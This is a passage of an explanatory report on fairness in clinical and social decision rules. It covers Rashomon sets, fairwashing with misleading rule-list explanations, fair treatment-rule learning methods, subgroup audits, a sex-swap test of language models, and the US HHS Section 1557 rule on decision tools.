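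| Average gap in denying parole, in percentage points | 8 decisions, alone | 16 decisions, with AI | 32 decisions, with AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the sexes | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Between the races | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| From coin tosses | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

The measured gaps shrink at almost the same rate as the coin's, so the experiment gives little reason to believe that the charts made people fairer. Daish and colleagues report that the differing numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation they ran beforehand, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Comparing equal numbers of decisions in each condition would settle whether the charts made a difference.

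Explanations also don't help people who skip them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that, contrary to its assumption, participants did not read every explanation in detail. Warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used an invented diagnosis task to test warnings given before people work with a biased AI, and concludes that they reduce how much of the bias people pick up. This agrees with the result for the message about bathrooms in the apartment experiment.

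Two studies with clinicians are related, but neither tested whether people notice faults in a model they can read. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* randomly assigned 50 American physicians to watch a video of either a white man or a Black woman complaining of chest pain, and gave them AI help with the case. The researchers were looking for bias in the physicians' own decisions and did not ask them to find it in the AI. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers gave clinicians scrambled explanations of recommended insulin doses without telling them, to see whether they trusted the system blindly.

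None of these studies gave clinicians a readable treatment rule and asked them to look for sex or race bias, and an experiment that did so is hard to find, if one exists. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by showing clinicians three versions of a short rule: one with the condition "male", one with a weight limit that mostly excludes women, and one with neither condition. The third version is essential because, without it, a reader who objects to every rule would seem to detect bias perfectly. Clinicians would plausibly notice a men-only rule quickly, but this is untested, and the loan experiment gives reason to doubt that they would do as well with a proxy such as the weight limit.

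### Many different rules can fit the same data

So far the faults were in plain view or could be worked out from what people saw. Readers have a harder task when a developer can choose among several rules and shows them only one. Such a choice nearly always exists. Statisticians call the collection of rules that perform almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For treatment rules it can be written as

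R(ε) = {π : V(π) ≥ V(π*) − ε},

where π* is the rule with the highest policy value and ε is a difference too small to matter or to detect.

Suppose a clinic has 500 men and 500 women, and 450 of the men but only 50 of the women weigh more than 70 kg. The rules "treat if male" and "treat if over 70 kg" make the same decision for 900 of the 1,000 patients. They differ only for the 50 lighter men and the 50 heavier women. If the drug adds 4 units of health for those men and 3 for those women, the values of the two rules differ by

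(50 × 4 − 50 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.05 units.

When patients' outcomes typically vary by 10 units, a study of this size has almost no chance of detecting that difference. The data therefore can't show which rule is better, and a developer can print the one that uses weight. That rule treats 90% of the men and 10% of the women, a gap of 80 percentage points, compared with 100 under the rule that names sex.

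This can happen without any dishonesty. An algorithm might choose weight because of a few unusual patients, and would choose sex in a slightly different sample. The septic shock tree described earlier was about that unstable. A reader who finds no mention of sex in a printed rule should therefore ask what other rules performed almost as well. A large Rashomon set can also help patients, because it may contain a rule that treats men and women more equally with almost no loss in the average outcome.

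### Fairwashing

A company could deliberately exploit the same freedom to hide an unfair model that nobody can read. If an auditor asked for an explanation of the model's decisions, the company could look for a short rule list that mostly agrees with the model but appears fairer, and present that as the explanation. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named this practice and built an algorithm, LaundryML, to show how easy it is.

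LaundryML first records the hidden model's decisions about a group of people. It then looks for rule lists that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK.

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the hidden model decide differently. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in the share who get a favourable decision. K is the number of rules, and λ is a small penalty that keeps the list short. The user sets β between 0 and 1. At 0 the algorithm looks for the most accurate copy, and higher values give more weight to making the list look fair.

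An invented example shows how β changes the choice. Both lists have four rules, and λ is 0.005.

| | Disagreement | Unfairness | Total when β = 0 | Total when β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful list | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 0.110 |
| Flattering list | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.110 | 0.095 |

Setting β to 0 favors the faithful list, while setting it to 0.5 favors the flattering one. The researchers generated 50 candidate lists for each of 12 settings. They kept only those at most half as unfair as the hidden model and chose the one that agreed with that model most often.

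The experiments used two standard datasets. In the first, the hidden model used American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the protected attribute was sex. In the second, it predicted whether people with a criminal record in Florida would reoffend, and the protected attribute was race.

| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the hidden model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
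| Unfairness of the displayed list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Share of decisions on which they agree | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Importance rank of the protected attribute, hidden model | 2nd | 5th |
| Importance rank of the protected attribute, displayed list | last | 13th |

The reoffending list is a poor disguise because it gets a quarter of the decisions wrong. Even the income list would fail a simple check. If an auditor compared it with 50 of the model's decisions, chosen at random, the chance of finding no mismatch would be 0.908⁵⁰, or less than 1%. But the company could reply that every explanation is approximate, and an auditor who had accepted that in advance would have no grounds to object.

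Misleading explanations of single decisions are harder to catch, because each has to match the model for only one person. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. With β at 0.9, they found a rule list for each woman that matched the model's decision about her and showed no gap between men and women with similar characteristics. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives a simpler example. A bank that prefers one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that a doubled income would have secured the loan, when belonging to that group would have been enough.

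In 2019, LaundryML's misleading explanations worked slightly less well on people outside the group they were built for, which offered some hope of detection. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) weakened that hope. It reports that such explanations can also hide unfairness in new decisions, and even in other hidden models. It proposes measuring the range of unfairness among all the explanations that agree closely with a model. A wide range gives whoever picks the explanation a lot of room to mislead.

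### Law students and a disguised bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such disguises work on people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 characteristics a model should and should not use. All of the students objected to race and gender. They most often favored using whether a defendant had been in jail before and whether the defendant had missed earlier court dates.

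The researchers then built a rule set that used race and gender and ignored the two popular characteristics. They also built three explanations of it, each agreeing with the real rules on more than 97% of cases. Forty-one of the students each saw either the real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the real rules | Share who would deploy the model |
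|---|---|---|
| The real rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Race, gender and the two popular characteristics | 98.9% | 10% |
| None of these four characteristics | 97.3% | 70% |
| Only the two popular characteristics | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are imprecise (9.1% is probably one student out of 11), but the difference between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be chance. The students' written reasons confirm that they mainly looked for race and gender. Six other students could explore the model in several ways, such as asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it.

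Such disguises work through proxies. In the extreme case, where two characteristics always take the same value, a rule about one makes exactly the same decisions as a rule about the other. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a more general result. It limits how often a clean explanation has to disagree with the hidden model:

disagreement ≤ e + 2r + a.

Here e is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the hidden model, and r is how often the best model without race and gender disagrees with it. The last term, a, is the extra disagreement from writing that second model as short rules that also leave out race and gender. If each of the three is 1%, some explanation without race and gender disagrees with the hidden model in at most 4% of cases.

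### Does deploying the readable rule solve the problem?

Researchers who favour readable models have a good reply to all this. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining black boxes and use readable models from the start. A post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. If a hospital uses the readable rule itself to make decisions, there is no hidden model for the text to misrepresent. (Rudin also helped develop CORELS, the rule-learning method that Aïvodji and colleagues adapted for LaundryML, so the same technique can produce an honest model or a disguise.)

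The bail experiment partly supports Rudin. The "hidden" model was itself a readable rule set, and nearly all the students rejected it when they saw its actual rules. They could spot the fault by reading because the rules named race and gender.

Suppose a court deployed the most trusted explanation as its actual rule. This would rule out fairwashing, since the text would match the decisions exactly, but the rule would still agree with the rejected rules on 98.2% of cases. If Black and white defendants were equally numerous and the rejected rules rated Black defendants risky 20 percentage points more often, the new rule could reduce that gap by at most 1.8 / 0.5 = 3.6 points, leaving at least 16.4. Most of the students would approve of it. A readable rule can still discriminate through proxies when it is the one actually deployed, as the weight limit in the clinic example does.

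Rudin also assumes that the printed rule is the one running. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that readable models need the cooperation of whoever trains and operates them, and a reader of a published paper can't tell what a hospital's software does. The software could differ from the published rule by accident. It might still be running last year's version, read weights in pounds as kilograms, or fill in a missing weight with the average for all patients, which is too high for most women. A readable rule can also take another model's risk score as an input, in which case the reader can see only how the rule uses that score.

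An auditor with access to the software can test for such differences by running it on patients' data and comparing its decisions with the printed rule. If the auditor finds no mismatch in 300 randomly chosen patients, they can be 95% confident that the two differ for less than about 1% of patients. That 1% might still include every member of a small minority, so the auditor should take a separate sample from each group. If a rule has only a few yes-or-no conditions, like the insulin rule, the auditor can try every combination. The auditor should also check decisions the software has made about real patients, because it may receive different data in daily use than in a test.

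With this much access, the auditor could also count decisions by sex and race, which would be more informative than any explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that post-hoc methods cannot reliably certify a model as fair from its inputs and outputs alone. A readable rule still helps, since it indicates which patients to test and why two groups fare differently.

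### What people expect explanations to do for fairness

Researchers often promise that explanations will make AI fairer. Luca Deck, Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl examined such promises in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024). Goyal and colleagues list several hopes: that explanations will reveal why an algorithm discriminates, expose gaps in how its developers defined the problem, or show that it complies with fairness requirements.

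The first two mostly concern developers, who have good reason to want an accurate explanation of their own model. The third concerns a company that must satisfy someone else and benefits from choosing the explanation that looks best. An auditor who relies on explanations to check compliance should therefore choose the method and the test cases without the company's help, and ask to see the other rules that performed about as well.

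## Treatment rules trained to be fair, and audits by subgroup

People who read a rule can object to a condition on sex, but they tend to overlook a condition on college or weight that acts as a proxy for sex. Researchers have therefore developed methods that don't depend on a reader noticing the bias. Some restrict training so that the algorithm looks only for rules that meet a chosen fairness standard. Others don't change the training, but measure how the finished rule or score treats each group.

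### Fairness as a condition of training

Frauen and colleagues write both fairness standards in a form that an algorithm can use. With S for the protected attribute, action fairness requires

π(X) ⊥ S,

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". If the rule treats 60% of men, it must also treat 60% of women. Value fairness concerns the value of the rule within a single group s,

Vₛ(π) = E[Y(π(X)) | S = s],

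and it has two versions. Envy-free fairness limits the difference in value between any two groups to a tolerance α. Max-min fairness looks for the rule that gives the worst-off group the highest possible value.

The two versions can lead to very different treatment. In the earlier example, the drug adds 10 units of health for men and 2 for women, and 80% of the clinic's patients are men. Treating everyone leaves a gap of 8 units. A rule could close the gap by treating all the women and one man in five, chosen by lottery. Both sexes would then gain 2 units on average, but the policy value would fall from 8.4 to 2, and no woman would be better off. Max-min fairness allows the clinic to treat everyone, because treating more men takes nothing from the women.

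Frauen and colleagues prove that max-min fairness changes nothing if the rule may use sex freely, because choosing the best treatment for each patient already gives every group its highest possible value. It starts to matter when action fairness forces men and women to share one rule.

The method, FairPol, has two steps. In the first, three neural networks train together. One converts a patient's characteristics, excluding sex, into a set of numbers called a representation. The second predicts the outcome from the representation, and the third predicts the patient's sex from it. Training adjusts the representation so that the outcome stays predictable but predictions of sex are no better than chance. Any rule that uses only the representation should then come close to action fairness.

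In the second step, FairPol searches for the rule with the best policy value. To add envy-free fairness, it maximises

V̂(π) − λ × (largest gap in value between groups),

where a larger λ gives more weight to equality. For max-min fairness, it maximises the lowest group value instead.

In the simulation where action fairness had cut one group's value to 0.01, adding max-min fairness raised that value to 0.73 but lowered the other group's from 1.45 to 0.73.

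The researchers also tested FairPol on data from Oregon, which in 2008 offered free Medicaid health insurance to about 30,000 uninsured low-income adults. The rule assigns the insurance with the aim of lowering medical costs. Higher values are better.

| Fairness condition | Value for men | Value for women | Correlation between sex and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 0.165 | 0.129 |
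| Action fairness only | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.015 |
| Envy-free fairness | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Max-min fairness | 0.100 | 0.157 | 0.057 |

Action fairness nearly removed the link between sex and the decision, but left both sexes slightly worse off. The value conditions did little to narrow the gap in value between men and women, which was 0.064 without any condition, 0.067 with envy-free fairness and 0.057 with max-min fairness. The men's value varied by about 0.01 between runs, so the improvement with max-min fairness may be noise.

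A clinician could not read the resulting rule, because FairPol's decisions come from a neural network that works on numbers with no everyday meaning.

### Ranking people within their own group

Bearth and colleagues try to combine action fairness with a tree that people can read. Their main test uses data on programmes for job seekers, but the same steps would work for medical treatments. The data cover 64,262 people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. Each could get one of five kinds of programme or none, and the outcome is how many of the next 31 months they spent in work. The protected groups are the four combinations of sex and nationality (Swiss or foreign). The tree can use age, previous earnings and whether a person has a degree.

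An outcome model first estimates a score for every person under every option, which is the expected number of months in work. The researchers then adjust each feature A so that it has the same distribution in every group:

Ã = F⁻¹(Fₛ(A)).

Here Fₛ(A) is a person's rank within their own group, from 0 to 1, and F⁻¹ converts that rank into the value at the same rank in the whole population. A foreign woman at the 30th percentile of earnings among foreign women gets the same adjusted earnings as a Swiss man at the 30th percentile among Swiss men.

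Yes-or-no features produce ties, which the method breaks at random. If 40% of a group have no degree, each of them gets a random rank between 0 and 0.4, and each person with a degree gets one between 0.4 and 1. The researchers can adjust the scores the same way as the features.

A search then finds the best tree of a fixed depth on the adjusted data. The tree splits people by their rank within their group, such as whether they are in the lowest 30% for earnings. To make the tree readable again, the researchers convert each rank back into francs or years, separately for each group.

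With the invented weights from the HIV example, a cut-off at the 30th percentile for each sex is about 58 kg for women and 70 kg for men. The same share of women and men falls below the cut-off, so weight no longer acts as a proxy for sex. But a woman and a man who both weigh 65 kg now get different treatments. If the drug's effect depends on actual weight, the adjustment makes the rule medically worse for at least one of them.

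### What the Swiss results show

The researchers measure inequality between groups with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link between group and programme) to 1 (a perfect link). When a policy uses only two programmes,

V = √(χ² / n),

where χ² is the usual test statistic for a link between two characteristics and n is the number of people. If half the people are women and a policy gives a course to 60% of women and 40% of men, V is 0.2.

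| Policy | Estimated months in work | Cramér's V | Readable, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.528 | 0.065 | no |
| Option with the highest score for each person | 18.174 | 0.097 | no |
| Option with the highest adjusted score | 18.152 | 0.028 | no |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.873 | 0 | yes |
| Tree that can use sex and nationality | 17.909 | 0.459 | yes |
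| Tree without sex and nationality | 17.882 | 0.266 | yes |
| Tree with adjusted scores only | 17.880 | 0.248 | yes |
| Tree with adjusted features | 17.883 | 0.089 | no |
| The same tree in ordinary units | 17.884 | 0.087 | yes |
| Tree with adjusted features and scores, in ordinary units | 17.882 | 0.077 | yes |

Removing sex and nationality from the tree left a V of 0.266, because age, earnings and degrees still acted as proxies for them. Adjusting the features removed most of the remaining link, lowering V to 0.077. With two groups of equal size, that drop would mean a gap of about 17 percentage points shrank to about 6.

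Bearth and colleagues conclude that making the trees fairer reduced employment very little in this case. Judging by the table, the likely reason is that the trees gained almost nothing by treating people differently. Sending everyone to a computer course is perfectly fair by this standard, and the researchers' preferred tree, in the last row, beats it by only 0.009 months, or less than seven hours of employment over 31 months. A disease in which patients differ widely in how they respond to treatment would be a harder test.

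The nearly constant averages also don't show losses for individuals. Compared with the tree that simply leaves out sex and nationality, the preferred tree lowered expected employment by an average of 1.0 month in one cluster and 2.2 months in another, affecting 577 people in total. Another 595 people gained similar amounts. Most of those affected were older and had low earnings.

V did not reach zero because the method adjusts the features one at a time. Suppose half of each sex is over 40 and half has low earnings. Older men mostly earn more, so only 10% of men are both over 40 and low earners. Older women mostly earn less, so 40% of women are both. Age and earnings each look the same for both sexes, but a rule for older people with low earnings would cover women at four times the rate of men. The Swiss tree uses this combination to assign vocational courses.

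Results also depended on which employment outcome was used. When the researchers counted only employment from the second year onwards, the adjusted trees came close to a V of zero, and the unadjusted tree was more unequal when it left out sex and nationality than when it used them.

### Is the converted tree still readable?

The finished tree first splits people by sex and nationality. Each of the four groups then has its own cut-offs for age and earnings and its own split by degree. A person can follow these splits, but some are partly random. Where many people share the value at a cut-off, the tree randomly sends a stated percentage of them one way and the rest the other. Two people with identical records can therefore get different courses, which a doctor using such a rule would find hard to explain to patients.

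The tree is also easy to misjudge. Someone who checks it for bias will see sex and nationality at the top and different cut-offs below, much like the bail rules that nearly all the law students rejected. They would need to know how age, earnings and degrees are distributed in each group to see that these cut-offs make the allocation more equal. Someone who only searched for the word "female" would flag this tree but not the one with a V of 0.266.

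### Fair rules for stroke patients and health insurance

Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, extend action fairness to more than two treatments. They measure inequality as

½ Σₖ |P(treatment k | group 1) − P(treatment k | group 0)|,

which is the share of one group that would have to change treatment to match the other. Their method also trains a network to guess the protected attribute, but it learns the representation and the treatment rule at the same time, where FairPol learns them in sequence.

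One test uses the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned 19,435 patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. The protected attribute is whether a patient's country is among the 30 richest by income per person.

| Method | Inequality in treatment | Estimated share alive and independent after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method (MOML) | 22.4% | 37.6% |
| The same method without the country variable | 7.6% | 37.3% |
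| FairPol, adapted to four treatments | 5.8% | 38.2% |
| FairITR | 3.7% | 38.4% |

Deleting the country variable helped a good deal here, but deleting the group variable did not reliably help elsewhere. In data on 5,735 critically ill patients, grouped by private or other insurance, deleting insurance type made two standard methods slightly more unequal. In the stroke trial, as in the Swiss study, making rules fairer reduced their performance only slightly. All ten rules compared in the trial had estimated success rates between 37.3% and 38.4%.

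Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Optimal Individualized Decision Rules with Conditional Demographic Parity*, derive a formula for the best rule that treats two groups at equal rates. It sets a separate minimum benefit for each group:

- treat members of group 1 if their expected benefit exceeds ω / P(group 1)
- treat members of group 0 if their expected benefit exceeds −ω / P(group 0)

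The number ω is just large enough to equalise the rates. Suppose a clinic has 80% men and 20% women, men would otherwise get the drug more often, and ω is 1. Men need an expected gain of more than 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 units to get the drug. Women qualify with any expected gain above −1 / 0.2 = −5, so the rule gives the drug to some women even though it is expected to harm them. Whenever the rates need correcting, the formula puts one group's minimum expected gain below zero. Accepting an expected loss might be tolerable for free insurance, but few doctors would accept it for a drug with serious side effects.

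Cui and colleagues offer two ways to relax the requirement. Decision-makers can allow a gap up to a size they choose, or they can require equal rates only among people who share a characteristic they consider legitimate, such as income or, in medicine, severity of illness.

They tested both on 7,135 people from the Oregon data, comparing those who used English-language materials with those who didn't. The outcome was medical debt. With a tolerance of 30 percentage points, the rule had a gap of 27 points between the groups and reduced debt by an estimated $982 per person. With no tolerance, the gap was 2 points and the reduction was $973. When they required equality only within each of three income bands, the average gap fell from 29 points to 7 and the reduction from $993 to $988. These differences in debt are much smaller than the variation between repeated tests.

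Equal treatment rates have a stronger justification when the recorded outcome is biased. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a doctor's health scores understate how much minority patients gain from free care. Under a rule learned from these scores, minority patients must have greater need than others to receive it. Checking value fairness with the same scores could not correct this error, but requiring equal treatment rates would, because both groups in the example need care equally often. The care-management algorithm's target, cost, was a biased measure of this kind.

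### A surgery rule that treats the sexes alike at each level of severity

Requiring equality only among patients with the same severity can be an incomplete standard of fairness, though it sounds natural for medicine. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) show this in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* with an invented cancer operation. Severity w runs from 0 to 1, and the operation raises the chance of surviving two years by w/3 for men and women alike. At a severity of 0.6, for example, 20 more of every 100 patients survive two years if they have the operation. The hospital operates on everyone with a severity above 0.5.

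The rule doesn't mention sex, and a man and a woman with equally severe cancer get the same decision and the same expected benefit. But men in the example tend to have more severe cancer. Working through the equations for 1,000 patients of each sex gives these numbers:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have surgery | 750 | 250 |
| Patients who would survive only with surgery | 222 | 111 |
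| Those among them who have surgery | 194 (seven-eighths) | 56 (half) |

(Plecko and Bareinboim describe women as 50% less likely to have surgery. The gap is 50 percentage points, which makes them two-thirds less likely.)

Half of the women whom surgery would save don't get it, compared with one-eighth of the men. More of these women have moderate cancer, for which surgery saves fewer of the patients who have it. The hospital can't identify these women in advance because it knows only each patient's severity.

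To save the same fraction of women, the hospital would have to lower the women's cut-off to a severity of about 0.22 and operate on 607 women instead of 250. The operation saves about 7 in 100 women at that severity, while men with a severity just under 0.5 would still not get it, though it would save 17 in 100 of them.

Plecko and Bareinboim defend the original rule. Their standard, benefit fairness, requires that patients with the same expected benefit have the same chance of treatment whatever their sex. The surgery rule meets this standard but fails action fairness. They regard benefit fairness as a minimum, because the benefit may differ for reasons that people consider unjust. If women's cancer responded less well because hospitals gave them worse care after surgery, a rule based on benefit would add to the injustice. Their method breaks the difference in benefit down by cause, so that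 decision-makers can choose which causes to correct for. The method relies on a causal diagram, which someone has to draw from medical knowledge.

### Comparing errors between groups

An audit by subgroup can start from a finished system, whether or not anyone can read it. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, test how well such audits work. KAISEN audits models that predict illness or death. It divides patients into groups, compares the model's errors, looks for the cause, tries to correct the errors and then watches for new gaps over time. Its main measure, the equalised odds difference, is the larger of two gaps:

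max(|TPRₐ − TPR_b|, |FPRₐ − FPR_b|).

TPR is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and FPR is the share of patients without it whom the model flags.

All the data are synthetic, with 12,000 patients in each simulated cohort, 16 diseases and 15 characteristics such as race, sex and insurance. The researchers built disparities into the data and gave the models none of the 15 characteristics. The models still had an average gap of 0.51 between insurance groups, because other variables acted as proxies. The data can be used to test whether the audit finds the built-in disparities, but the figures don't measure disparities in real hospitals.

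Small groups were a serious problem. The table shows how often the audit would detect a true gap of 5 percentage points.

| Patients in each group | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| 500 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 15% |
| 2,000 | 26% |
| 4,000 | 45% |
| 8,000 | 73% |
| 12,000 | 88% |

Large numbers are necessary because only patients who have the condition count towards the rate of missed cases. Roy and colleagues calculate the smallest gap that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting as roughly

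2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n⁺),

where n⁺ is the number of patients with the condition in the smallest group and p is a reference rate, which they set at 0.3. For age, the smallest group had about 30 such patients, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. The measured gap was 11 points and was not significant for any disease, which does not show that the models treated age groups equally.

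Small groups can also make a gap look too large. The largest gap in the study, 0.70, was between combinations of race and insurance, but the smallest combination had an average of three patients with the condition. With three patients, the share flagged can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The researchers report these gaps but don't claim them as findings.

To find the cause of a gap, KAISEN replaces a group's values for suspected proxies with typical values from another group and records how far the predictions move. With the right proxies and a single cause, it classified all 144 test cases correctly. With unrelated variables instead, it missed the cause in all 48 cases, and in 36 of them it reported no material disparity, as it would for a fair model. An auditor who suspects weight when the real proxy is haemophilia could get the same result.

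Choosing a separate risk threshold for each group reduced the gap between insurance groups in all 48 test runs, from an average of 0.51 to 0.22. Recalibrating the probabilities for each group made them more accurate but reduced the gap in only 19 runs. A hospital that recalibrated and then checked only the accuracy of the probabilities might therefore think it had fixed the problem, even if the gap had not shrunk.

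A treatment rule is harder to audit in this way. Hospitals eventually learn whether a patient had sepsis, so they can count missed cases, but they have no record of whether a patient got the wrong treatment. The auditor can count how often each group gets each treatment but has to estimate the policy value for each group.

### Letting an algorithm find the groups

KAISEN compares groups that someone has chosen. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, presents a method that searches for the groups itself, adapted from tests of whether exam questions are harder for some students than for others of equal ability. It sorts people by a characteristic such as age and adds up the model's errors in that order:

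W(t) = (1 / (σ√n)) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄).

Rᵢ is the prediction minus the true value for person i, R̄ is the average error, σ is the errors' standard deviation, and the sum covers the first fraction t of the n people. If the model is equally accurate at every age, the total stays near zero. If its predictions are too high for young people and too low for older ones, the total rises and then falls, peaking at the age where the errors change. For a single characteristic, a peak above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. FairTree splits the data at the strongest peak and repeats the search in each part. It also tests separately whether errors are more scattered in one group, which can mean the model had too few examples of that group.

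In simulations with 500 people, FairTree detected a moderate difference in error between two groups 99.9% of the time when the groups were the same size, 91% when the smaller group had 100 people, and only 32% when it had 50. Detection drops because the expected peak given by the formula is lower when the groups are unequal. If the average errors differ by half a standard deviation, the expected peak is about 2.8 for groups of equal size but only 1.0 when one group has 50 people.

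FairTree can also misidentify the cause of a bias when characteristics are linked. In simulations of automated essay marking, the marks were biased against one essay topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always detected a problem but identified the correct cause in only 66% of the simulations. In medicine, it might attribute an error to sex when the cause is weight, or the reverse. Debelak's test on real data used census records of income with artificial errors added, so how FairTree performs on patients is still unknown.

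### Changing only the recorded sex

The swap test is simpler. An auditor changes a patient's recorded sex, leaves everything else alone and runs the system again. For a treatment rule, the result is the share of patients for whom

π(x, male) ≠ π(x, female).

The diabetes rules needed the same check, but by race instead of sex. The check works just as well on systems that have no rule to read.

Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, applied it to four language models. Clinicians wrote 50 case descriptions across 44 specialties in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. The researchers produced a male and a female version of each, asked the models for the five most likely diagnoses ten times per version, and combined the answers into one list for each sex.

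| Model | Pairs of lists with at least one different diagnosis |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 58% |

These percentages probably overstate the effect of sex. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two lists for the same man can also differ. A control would compare two sets of ten answers for patients of the same sex, but the study's methods include no such comparison. Raising the setting that controls this randomness reduced the overlap between gpt-4o-mini's male and female lists from 0.76 to 0.50. A different list is also not necessarily worse. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

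The same study shows why removing sex from a record may not be enough. When the models had to guess a patient's sex from a case that omitted it, all four called every cardiology and urology patient male and every psychiatry and rheumatology patient female. Three of the four usually declined to guess when allowed to, and DeepSeek declined 58% of the time. The guesses show that the models associate the rest of the case with one sex, but they don't prove that the models use an assumed sex when they diagnose.

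The swap test cannot detect this kind of influence, because it changes only the stated sex. If a rule doesn't use sex, the test finds no difference for any patient. The HIV rule would therefore pass, however its weight limits affect women. The old liver score would pass too, but MELD 3.0 would fail because it adds points for women to correct a disadvantage.

An auditor could try to change the proxies along with the recorded sex, for example by adding 12 kg when changing a patient's record from female to male. That requires knowing which variables to change and by how much, and KAISEN's test with the wrong variables shows how badly the method can fail without that knowledge. Some changes also produce impossible patients, such as a man with a history of hysterectomy.

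### What these methods need

To read a rule, a person needs only its text and some medical knowledge. The other methods need data, as the table shows.

| Method | Recorded sex or race | Enough patients in each group | Credible estimates of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for action fairness | yes | yes | yes, to find the best rule |
| Training for value fairness | yes | yes | yes, for each group |
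| Counting treatments by group | yes | yes | no |
| Comparing prediction errors | yes | yes | no, but the true outcomes must be known |
| Comparing policy values by group | yes | yes | yes, for each group |
| Swap test | no, the auditor supplies it | no | no |

Some of the fair rules also need group membership for every new patient. The Swiss tree uses a person's sex and nationality to assign a programme, and the formula from Cui and colleagues uses group membership to determine which minimum benefit applies. FairPol uses sex only during training. Roy and colleagues warn that hospital records often lack such characteristics or code them poorly. If patients with missing entries differ from the rest, an audit that leaves them out can give the wrong answer.

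If about half of all patients qualify for both drugs, a count based on the HIV trial's 189 women and 867 men could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 percentage points or more between the sexes among future patients. Estimates of health outcomes would be even less certain. A hospital with a few dozen women on a treatment each year would have to combine its records with those of other hospitals, whose patients and prescribing habits may differ.

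## Laws that ask what goes into a medical decision tool

The main American rule on bias in medical decision tools relies on lists of the tools' inputs. It requires hospitals to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Hospitals can get these lists just by asking vendors, but many lack the data for a subgroup audit.

### The duty to identify inputs

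The US Department of Health and Human Services' final rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (HHS, 2024), implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It applies to health programmes that the department funds or runs and to the state insurance exchanges. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that any provider receiving Medicare payments must comply, which includes nearly every American hospital. The rule generally doesn't cover a company that only sells a tool to hospitals.

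The provision on decision tools, 45 CFR 92.210, has three parts:

- Part (a) bans discrimination through the use of decision tools. It took effect on 5 July 2024.
- Part (b) requires "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It took effect on 1 May 2025.
- Part (c) requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool identified under part (b). It took effect on the same day.

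The proposed rule covered "clinical algorithms", but the final rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists flowcharts, formulas and calculators among the examples, so the rule applies to a printed if-then list as well as to a neural network. Manatt adds that HHS wrote parts (b) and (c) after commenters described how hard it was to tell whether a tool had discriminatory features.

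HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains what the office would count as a reasonable effort. The letter suggests that hospitals read published research, keep a register of their tools and ask vendors about inputs. If a vendor won't answer, a hospital could use the swap test described earlier to check whether the tool's output changes with a patient's recorded race or sex. The office expects more from a large hospital with its own IT department than from a small practice. It also expects to examine the use of race more closely than the use of age, because age more often has a sound clinical purpose.

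The letter's best example is an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. One widely used version multiplied the result by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower. A patient with an estimate of 18 before the multiplier got 20.9 (18 × 1.16) if a doctor recorded them as Black, and so did not qualify. The multiplier was visible in the equation, so anyone with a duty to check the inputs would find it, and hospitals could switch to a newer equation without it.

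### Where the rule stands in December 2026

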